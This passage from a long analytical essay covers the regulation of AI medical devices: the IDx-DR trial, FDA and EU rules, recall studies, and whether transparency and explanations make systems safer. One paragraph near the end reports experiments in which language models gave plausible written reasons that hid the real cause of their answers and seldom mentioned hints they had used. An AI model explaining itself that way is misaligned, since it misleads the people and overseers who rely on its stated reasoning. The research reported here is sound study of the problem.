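The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a person's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of Class I software may declare conformity themselves. For Class IIa and above, a notified body must audit the maker's quality management and examine technical documentation.

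Every maker must write a clinical evaluation, which may draw on trials of the product, published studies, or data about an equivalent device. The Regulation leaves much of the method open, and *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review published in September 2026, notes that it does not specify how to study AI devices. The review also reports that makers often train a device on data from one institution and test it on similar data, so good results may not carry over to another hospital.

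*Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* explains that the instructions must give users the safety and performance information relevant to them. The public gets less information, since makers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices. Most AI devices therefore have no such summary, according to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*. The same article notes that the EU's device database does not record whether a product uses AI. A patient in France may find nothing official about a retinal screening program, even though a patient in the United States can read several pages about the trial behind a similar one.

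### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find the condition early, but fewer than half of American patients have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR, from the Iowa company IDx, lets staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery do the screening. An assistant photographs both eyes, and the software decides whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. No doctor has to look at the pictures. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

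*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence, a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. The people who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed photographs with a different camera and scanned the retina's thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the program's answers. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and held the results, so the company could not adjust anything midway.

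Full results were available for 819 people:

| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts did not |
|---|---|---|
| Program detected it | 173 | 65 |
| Program did not | 25 | 556 |

The program detected 173 of the 198 people who had the disease, a share called sensitivity, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a share called specificity. The trial had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, and after correction for this, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity was 90.7 per cent. The program missed about one in eight patients with the disease, but it detected 37 of the 38 whose disease, as graded from the photographs, threatened their sight.

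According to the abstract, the program exceeded targets of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. The statistical test described in the methods section was easier to pass, because it only required evidence that the true values were above 75 and 77.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the trial did not rule out a true value below 85. If the program had been wrong about all 40 people whom the experts could not grade, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

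An almost identical version had earlier achieved a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images, so a reviewer who had seen only that figure would have expected the program to miss about one in 33 patients with the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the later drop to novice photographers, a less selective group of patients, and more detailed reference pictures that revealed disease the program's own images could not show. The drop is probably the best argument in this case for testing a learned model where people will use it.

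How often a positive result is correct also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, 73 per cent of the people the program flagged had the disease. Suppose a clinic uses the same program to screen 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's corrected rates, the program would find 87 of the 100 and miss 13, but it would also flag about 84 of the other 900, so only about half of the people it flagged would have the disease.

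### Why the FDA accepted a one-in-eight miss rate

According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a later test may find a case that the first one missed, because retinopathy progresses slowly and the program tells patients with a negative result to come back in a year. A false alarm sends a patient to an eye specialist they should have seen anyway. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand detected on average only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases by the same grading scale.

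This reasoning holds only for the intended use. IDx-DR is intended for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. It does not screen for other diseases. In the trial it failed to flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the labelling warns that patients still need separate glaucoma checks. A patient told only that the computer found nothing wrong could easily miss the need for those checks.

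### What the regulator knew about the program's workings

IDx gave the FDA a hazard analysis, requirements, design specifications, tracing between them, test reports and a list of known faults. It also had to describe its algorithms in full, which was easier than describing a single large network would have been. Separate detectors look for tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, which eye doctors also look for, and another learned model combines the detectors' findings. Developers trained the detectors on more than a million patches of retinal images.

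The FDA wrote these demands into a regulation for all retinal diagnostic software. The regulation requires "a full characterization of technical parameters of the software, including algorithm(s)", according to eCFR, the online US federal regulations. It also requires clinical data on sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, tests of how much results vary between operators and cameras, a training programme, and labelling that summarises the trial. In a separate study for IDx-DR, 24 people each had their photographs taken ten times with different operators and cameras, and the program gave the same result every time for 23 of them.

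The regulation does not require the program to explain individual results, or the manufacturer to describe the training data or hand over source code. FDA reviewers may have seen more than the published summary shows, but outsiders cannot see the code, over which IDx claims copyright. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the clinic receives a message either to refer the patient to a specialist or to screen again in 12 months. A doctor who wants to know why the program flagged an eye has to examine the images or send the patient to someone who can.

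By IEEE 7001's measure, the system serves certifiers fairly well but does little for a user who wants a reason for its result. Accountability is unusually clear, because the maker accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls this arrangement exceptional and adds that the maker reports more than 1,000 clinics using the system, now called LumineticsCore.

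### Changes approved in advance

The trial tested one locked version of IDx-DR. IDx's application included a protocol stating how large a software change would require the company to return to the FDA, and an updated version went through 510(k) in 2022. Requiring a full submission for every significant improvement suits a learned model less well than a device like a scalpel, because developers may want to retrain the model whenever they have better data.

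The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the effect on risk, and the FDA reviews the plan with the device. For example, the maker of the X-ray program might plan to retrain it for a second brand of scanner. The plan would state how many new images will be used for testing and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. The maker can release the retrained version without another submission if it passes; otherwise, the old version stays in use.

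A maker cannot use the plan to give a device a new intended use. Within that limit, the plan resembles the AI Act's exemption for changes a provider has documented in advance, except that a public agency has read the plan. The FDA authorised the first such plans in 2020 and published its final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in August 2025. Makers have been slow to adopt them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that 16.7 per cent reported a plan.

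A wider draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device, from data collection to monitoring after sale. It suggests that makers give users a "model card", a short standard description of what a model does, how its developers tested it and where it performs poorly. The FDA appeared not to have finalized the guidance by December 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

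The FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts also published principles on transparency in June 2024. The principles define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when that is available. The causes of a system's behaviour are central to the definition in IEEE 7001 but secondary in the regulators' definition, which is consistent with what the FDA asked of IDx-DR.

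### What the public summaries leave out

IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, the latest authorised on 29 June. A year earlier the list had 1,451, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA says the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. About three quarters of the listed devices are for radiology.

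Few of those summaries are as informative as the one for IDx-DR. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2025, examined the summaries of 691 devices and found that 46.7 per cent gave no study design. Of those that did, 1.6 per cent described a randomised trial. Only 4.5 per cent of all the summaries gave the demographics of the people studied. Reporting may have improved since. In the study of devices from 2024, 15.5 per cent of summaries reported race or ethnicity, but fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

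*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) searched the public documents for all 903 devices on the list up to August 2024 to find clinical performance studies, in which a maker tests the device on data from patients. The documents reported such a study for 505 devices (56 per cent), stated that there was none for 218, and were unclear for the other 180.

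Far fewer makers test whether patients end up healthier. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical journals for every device on the list in December 2025. Only 34 had links to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital, though automated searches will miss some studies. This standard is hard to apply to every product, since a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber can be useful without a trial showing that it saves lives. But even a well-tested device can lack evidence that it improves patients' health. IDx-DR's trial measured agreement with experts rather than how many people kept their sight.

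The public evidence for European products is no better. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a survey of 100 CE-marked AI products, of which only 36 had peer-reviewed evidence of their performance. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 commercial products on questions about their purpose, development, ethics, validation and limits, and the scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent. All 14 makers stated their product's inputs and outputs, but only five named the places their training data came from.

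All these studies measure what the public can read, which is much less than regulators receive. Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA leaves most of the information in an application out of what it publishes. The agency may therefore have examined a trial that its summary doesn't mention. That possibility helps to defend the device, but it does less to help a hospital choose between two devices. Longer summaries would not necessarily solve the problem. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) hypothesise, but have not tested, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give patients little with which to judge fairness.

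### Recalls and missing clinical tests

If clinical testing catches faults, devices sold without it should fail more often. Recalls are only a rough measure of this, because a recall may mean anything from a software update to the removal of a machine, and a company that monitors its products closely may report more faults than a careless one.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times, including 109 recalls for wrong diagnoses or measurements. Adjusted for the kind of company, the year and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

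Lee and colleagues also found that 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because many AI devices were new when the study ended, and a device on sale for only 18 months cannot have had a recall in its third year. The odds of a recall for companies listed on a stock exchange were 5.9 times those for private ones. They suggest pressure from investors as a reason, but large companies also sell more units to more hospitals, so more people have the chance to notice a fault.

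Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which makers had recalled 43:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is threefold, but it shrinks after adjusting for other features. For a typical radiology device with no warning signs in the safety databases, Ren and colleagues estimated a 3.7 per cent chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and a 4.9 per cent chance without one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely. For devices with unclear information, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no difference. Whether a device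 included hardware mattered much more. Makers had recalled 12.1 per cent of the products that combined software with equipment and 2.1 per cent of the purely software ones.

The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they do not independently confirm each other. Together they make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but they do not reliably show how many.

### The dispute over 510(k)

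Lee and colleagues blame the 510(k) route in particular, because it does not require makers to test a device prospectively on people. Lunde adds that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. If the first device had thin evidence, a second can be cleared because it resembles the first, and a third because it resembles the second. Small differences can also accumulate until the latest product has little in common with the first. The Therac-25 is an early example of what can go wrong, since the older machines it resembled owed much of their safety to hardware that it lacked.

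In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, raised this objection more generally. It concluded that comparing a new device with older ones cannot establish that the new one is safe and effective, and it recommended replacing the 510(k) route. The FDA replied that it did not believe 510(k) should be eliminated, but that it was open to improvements. The agency more recently said that all 950 AI-enabled devices then on its list had undergone "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", including a check of whether the studies were diverse enough for the intended use (AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*).

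The retinal programs support the FDA's side. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that when the agency granted IDx-DR's De Novo request, it created a new type of device for which IDx-DR could serve as predicate. Any later retinal screener that uses 510(k) must meet the special rules for that type, including the clinical tests. The 510(k) route is therefore about as strict as the rules for each type of device. Among the AI devices that the FDA listed in July 2025, the most common type is software that processes radiological images. The special rules for that type refer to standards for image files and do not require clinical data.

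Reviewers can still request such data case by case, but outsiders then have to trust their judgement. Clinical requirements would be more convincing if they were written into the rules for every type of AI device whose errors could delay treatment. Lee and colleagues propose prospective tests, or clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. However, according to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA has considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k), and it has recently become somewhat less strict in some areas.

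### Generative models and monitoring after sale

No device on the FDA's list in September 2026 used generative AI. In March, the agency had given a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI, a company with a generative AI application for patients. The designation brings closer contact with reviewers but is not permission to sell. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper says it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

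The FDA discussion paper would grade each function by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not explain how these grades would correspond to Classes I to III. The law firm Katten describes another idea in the paper, a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on doctors' training. A model would first be tested on benchmarks and then have to perform well in clinical use. The device maker would remain responsible for the finished product even if another company supplied the underlying model.

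The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for strong monitoring afterwards. That would depend on someone collecting the data. In December 2026, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) reported that the FDA had hired ECRI, an independent non-profit, to track how AI devices perform in American hospitals. ECRI will ask hospitals to join and supply 12 months of data, test some devices in its laboratory, and publish the results on a website that regulators, makers and hospitals can use.

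## Whether a transparent system is thereby a safe one

A hospital that buys a robot or a diagnostic program may receive a transparency profile, a safety approval or both. They entitle the hospital to believe different things:

| | IEEE 7001 profile | Approval of a large aircraft | Approval of a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each audience can get certain information about the system | The design meets safety rules under which worse failures must be rarer | Benefits outweigh risks for the intended use, or the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale |
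| Who relies on it | Users, bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers | Airlines, crews, passengers | Hospitals, clinicians, patients |
| Evidence | Manuals, logs, explanation functions, company documents | Hazard assessments, fault trees, development records, tests | Risk analysis, software records, performance tests, sometimes a clinical trial |
| Threshold | Each feature is present or absent; the maker chooses the level | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion per flight hour, depending on severity | No general error rate; the regulator judges the device or its type |
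| After sale | The levels require no follow-up, though logs help to explain accidents | Mandatory inspections, accident investigations, power to ground the fleet | Incident reports, recalls, review of significant changes |

The transparency profile includes nothing about how often the system hurts people. This omission would matter little if transparent systems were reliably safe, so it is worth checking whether transparency and safety can change independently.

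### Doubling the collision rate

A hypothetical hospital has 20 robots that carry medicines and blood samples between wards. Together they make 500 trips a day, or 182,500 a year. They hit somebody about ten times in every million trips, or roughly twice a year. Under IEEE 7001, the maker rates the robots' transparency at levels 1 and 3 for users, because they have a manual and can answer "why did you just do that?" The ratings are level 2 for the public and lawyers, level 3 for certifiers and level 4 for investigators.

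The maker then switches to cheaper brakes. The robot takes longer to stop, and the collision rate doubles to 20 per million trips. The maker puts the longer stopping distance in the manual and gives certifiers the new specification and test results. The robot still has every feature that earned it its levels, so its profile stays the same.

A safety assessment would give a different result. If the hospital accepts at most 15 collisions per million trips, the robot passes with its old brakes but fails with the new ones.

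Establishing this from collisions alone would be slow. Even with the old brakes, the maker would need about 1.7 million trips, more than nine years' work at this hospital, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 15 per million. The maker would expect 17 collisions in that time, and a count of 17 is compatible with a true average of up to 25.5 collisions, or 15 per million trips. In practice it would combine records from many hospitals, or rely partly on brake tests and calculations.

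The hospital could also easily miss the doubling if it only counted collisions. The expected number rises from 1.8 to 3.7 a year, but the robots with good brakes would have four or more in about 11 per cent of years, and those with bad brakes would have two or fewer in about 29 per cent. An engineer could spot the longer stops within days from the logs, which record when each robot received a command to brake and when it stopped. The robots brake thousands of times a week. Transparency does contribute to safety here, provided that somebody reads the logs and has the authority to take the robots off the wards.

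### Removing the logs

Now suppose the maker restores the good brakes but removes the recorder. The robot's transparency level for investigators falls from 4 to 0, but the robot is just as safe, because its collision rate stays at ten per million.

A month later, the robot knocks over a nurse in a corridor. She says it came round the corner too fast, and the maker says she stepped in front of it. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether a sensor missed her, the brakes were worn or no robot could have stopped in time. If there is a fault, the other 19 robots may have it too. The hospital also loses its record of near misses, so if the next software update makes the robots worse, the hospital will find out only when more people are injured. The estimate of ten per million was accurate when the maker measured it, but the hospital has less and less reason to rely on it.

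Transparency and safety may still be correlated in practice, since a company that keeps good logs may also build good brakes. The closest evidence in medicine is in the recall studies by Lee and colleagues and Ren and colleagues, but any benefit there would come from clinical testing rather than from publishing it.

### What a certifier has to see

A more modest position is that transparency does not make a system safe but that nobody can certify safety without it. The argument runs as follows:

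1. Certifiers can judge only what they can examine.
2. Transparency lets them examine a system.
3. Therefore, certification needs transparency.

*IEEE P7001* says that transparency matters to certifiers because it exposes a system's decision-making for assurance. This makes transparency one way to examine a system, but the conclusion follows only if there is no other way. A certifier could instead buy ten robots, run them round a test corridor for a month and count the collisions, without any information from the maker.

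The word "examine" also has two meanings here. If examining a system includes reading test reports and specifications, the conclusion is nearly true by definition, because IEEE 7001 counts those documents as transparency for certifiers. If examining means following how the system reaches its decisions, the conclusion is much more interesting, and it would rule out certifying many learned models. Even then, transparency would be necessary for certification but not sufficient, because a certifier who can see everything may find that the robot is dangerous.

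European aviation treats transparency and safety separately. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a joint project between EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. The example is a neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images. The safety assessment considers which hazards the network's errors could contribute to, and how to detect images unlike those it learned from. Explainability is a separate topic, and one aim of the project was to identify what gaps, "if any", explanation techniques could fill in learning assurance, EASA's term for planned evidence that a trained model and its data are fit for their function.

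### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argues that a certifier does not have to understand how a system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled explanation. The justification for a treatment is evidence that it helps, ideally from trials. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument: people should judge machine learning models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

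London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. He concludes that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths, and that regulators should instead restrict each model to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. The FDA reasoned similarly when it authorised IDx-DR based largely on a trial.

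Testing a system in a trial seems a good answer to the claim that certifiers must follow its decision-making, but only when the trial is feasible. Several hundred patients were enough for IDx-DR, but the hospital robot would need 1.7 million trips, and no trial could be long enough to measure the rarest failures that aviation permits. Where testing cannot establish the failure rate, a certifier has to reason from the design, and so has to see it.

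Aspirin is also the same molecule in every pharmacy, whereas a model's performance can change when a company retrains it or a hospital buys a new scanner. London acknowledges this difficulty and recommends testing models on varied data and reassessing them as conditions change.

Another objection is that a program's accuracy helps patients only through what doctors do with its answers. If doctors ignore an accurate program because they cannot understand it, a slightly less accurate one that they understand might save more people. Whether doctors do make better use of a program they understand is an empirical question.

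### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for the opposite priority in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She mainly criticizes the practice of building a complex model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. The second model cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the first. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and users do not know which cases those are. Rudin wants developers to build interpretable models instead, which are simple or structured enough for people to follow directly.

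Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a one-sentence model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar error rates.

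The one-sentence model is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the items, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks that many judges may not know this. Anybody who read the one-sentence model would notice such an omission at once.

Rudin also describes a neural network for chest X-rays that was using the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. If a hospital uses portable machines mostly for patients who are too ill to move, the word would help to predict disease there. The network might then do very well in a trial at that hospital but fail in a clinic with different equipment, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on trials alone. London's remedy, testing in many different places, would probably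 reveal that the network fails somewhere, but finding out why would require inspecting the model.

London and Rudin would draw different conclusions from the case of a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than simpler models, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed them, so the researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about the risk under the care patients normally received, and that the mistake would be using it for a different task. He also warns that people who can read a model may mistake its correlations for causes. Both points are fair, but someone first has to notice that the data do not match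 the task, which is easier with a readable model.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. London objects to sacrificing accuracy, which this ban would not require. They still disagree about the facts, namely how often an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as the job applications that a hiring program ranks. She acknowledges that deep learning performs much better on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, so her case is much harder to make for a robot that has to recognise a nurse on camera.

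Her weaker proposal would require companies that sell a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would cost little, and certifiers could reasonably ask for it now.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Users are a further safeguard, because they can overrule a system when it is wrong. Failing to do so is called over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to it. Many people have hoped that explanations would reduce over-reliance.

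Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

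In the first experiment, 1,250 participants priced apartments with the help of a model. People who saw a simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but people who saw a formula corrected its bad prediction for an unusual apartment less than those who did not (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result. The formula seems to have distracted people from the unusual apartment, because in the last experiment the difference almost disappeared when the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The results show that understanding a model and noticing its mistakes are separate abilities, but the participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so the results do not show how a doctor would behave.

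Language models now produce explanations in fluent prose. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither:

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
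|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself, so a consistent explanation makes a wrong answer more dangerous.

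These figures come from unusually hard questions, but they show how overall accuracy can mislead anyone evaluating a safety feature. Suppose the same rates held for a system that is right nine times in ten. People would end up correct 63 per cent of the time with bare answers and 72 per cent with explanations, which would look like a clear improvement. Yet when the system was wrong, people would correctly overrule it 17 per cent of the time with explanations, compared with 22 per cent with bare answers. An assessor interested in accidents should look at these last two rates.

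Other recent results vary with the task and the user. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations led people without experience of AI to switch to a wrong suggestion in 73.3 per cent of cases, against 36.9 per cent for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than written explanations did, in 59 per cent of cases. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added analysis written by a language model to predictions about income and reoffending, and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations gave the best recovery from the AI's errors in one task and the worst in another, though the differences in the second task were not statistically significant.

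The clearest success involved experts inspecting images. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024) had Siemens factory workers each check 200 images of circuit boards and radiologists each check 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap marking the suspicious area. The heatmap improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

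A likely reason is that the heatmap directs an expert to something they can check. A worker who looks at the marked corner of a circuit board can see whether a component is missing, without knowing anything about the network. Links to sources also give the reader something to check. A paragraph of reasons can persuade readers while giving them less to check.

Heatmaps do not reliably help doctors read scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. Explanations can also make bad advice worse. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose the right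 antidepressant 35.7 per cent of the time without advice, but only 26.2 per cent of the time when given a wrong recommendation with an explanation of the patient features behind it.

Reviews of the medical research also report mixed results. According to *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and whether the AI was correct had the most consistent effects. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that relevant, good-quality explanations helped clinicians trust AI appropriately, but that clinicians could rely on it too much when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that well-designed explanations may partly make up for the trust a system loses by being unreliable. Manufacturers might welcome that effect, but it is alarming for safety because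 people should trust an unreliable system less.

A maker who wants to count the hospital robot's "why" function as a safety feature should therefore have to test it with nurses, including when the robot is about to do something wrong.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

An explanation can also predict a system's outputs well and still be wrong about their cause. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS's scores. The model used race as a factor, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can match the scores of one that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS did not depend on race except through those correlations.

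Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, mention that explanation methods have produced intuitively reassuring explanations for models that had not been trained at all. They still defend such methods. They point out that people rely on human experts, who often give reasons that do not match the mental process behind their judgement, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. An approximate explanation has some value, they argue, if it helps a doctor predict how a program will respond to different patients.

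Language models usually explain an answer by giving reasons why it is correct, but Kim and colleagues point out that these need not be the reasons the model gave it. Experiments confirm this. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but a plausible explanation is clearly not enough to show how a model reached its answer.

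This is a problem for the "honest" condition in IEEE 7001's definition of transparency. Hatherley and colleagues make a reasonable case that an inaccurate explanation can be useful, but it would still fail the definition. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, says that explanations such as heatmaps and written rationales also have to be accurate, and that most methods make a system look more interpretable than it is.

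An assessor could test the accuracy of the robot's explanations by changing the supposed cause. Suppose the robot stops in a corridor and reports that a trolley was in its way. The assessor replays the recorded sensor data in a simulator with the trolley removed, which is possible only because the robot keeps detailed logs. If the simulated robot still stops, the explanation was false or at least incomplete. Repeating this for a few hundred stops would give the share of explanations that pass the test. IEEE 7001 does not specify what share would be enough. It would be sensible to withhold level 3 for users until a maker has published such a figure.

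### Inspection, investigation and redress

The case for transparency as a safety measure is strongest when experts can inspect a system before it is sold, because they can look for particular faults. An inspector who knows about the "portable" X-rays can ask which machines produced the training images, and one who reads the robot's test plan can see that nobody tried it near a corner. The inspector needs time, independence and, as the FAA's experience with MCAS showed, full information from the maker. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* supports limiting what inspectors demand of learned models. It reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explainability.

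Investigation helps after something has gone wrong. *IEEE P7001* credits air accident investigation with contributing to the outstanding safety record of airlines, and robots could become safer in the same way if a collision in one hospital led to repairs to the robots in all the others. Logs can improve safety this way only if somebody acts on the findings soon enough, which did not happen after the first 737 MAX crash.

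Redress for an injury does not depend on making the robot safer. If a hospital robot hits a nurse in a corridor and breaks her wrist, a log of its speed and braking could settle whether it was at fault, and a contract that divides responsibility between the hospital and the maker could settle who pays for the injury. She would be owed both answers even if hers were the only collision in a million trips.

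Explanations for users have a narrower role, which is to help them predict what a system will do. Participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study did get better at predicting a simple model's output, and prediction is also useful to people who share a corridor with a robot. A porter who knows that the robot always passes on the left can step to the right. But a light showing which way the robot is about to turn would probably help the porter more than a spoken explanation of why it turned.

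## Why proofs of safety for conventional software do not carry over to machine learning

The makers of aircraft software give the regulator evidence that they worked carefully enough to make a serious mistake unlikely, rather than a literal proof that the software is safe. Much of this evidence has no equivalent for a trained model. Suppose a company builds a neural network that finds other aircraft in pictures from a camera on a light aeroplane and marks them on the pilot's screen. The code that runs the network could meet every objective of DO-178C, aviation's software standard, and the network could still overlook gliders.

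The argument for conventional software has four premises:

1. The requirements state everything the software has to do.
2. Each piece of code traces to a requirement, so a reviewer can find missing functions and unwanted ones.
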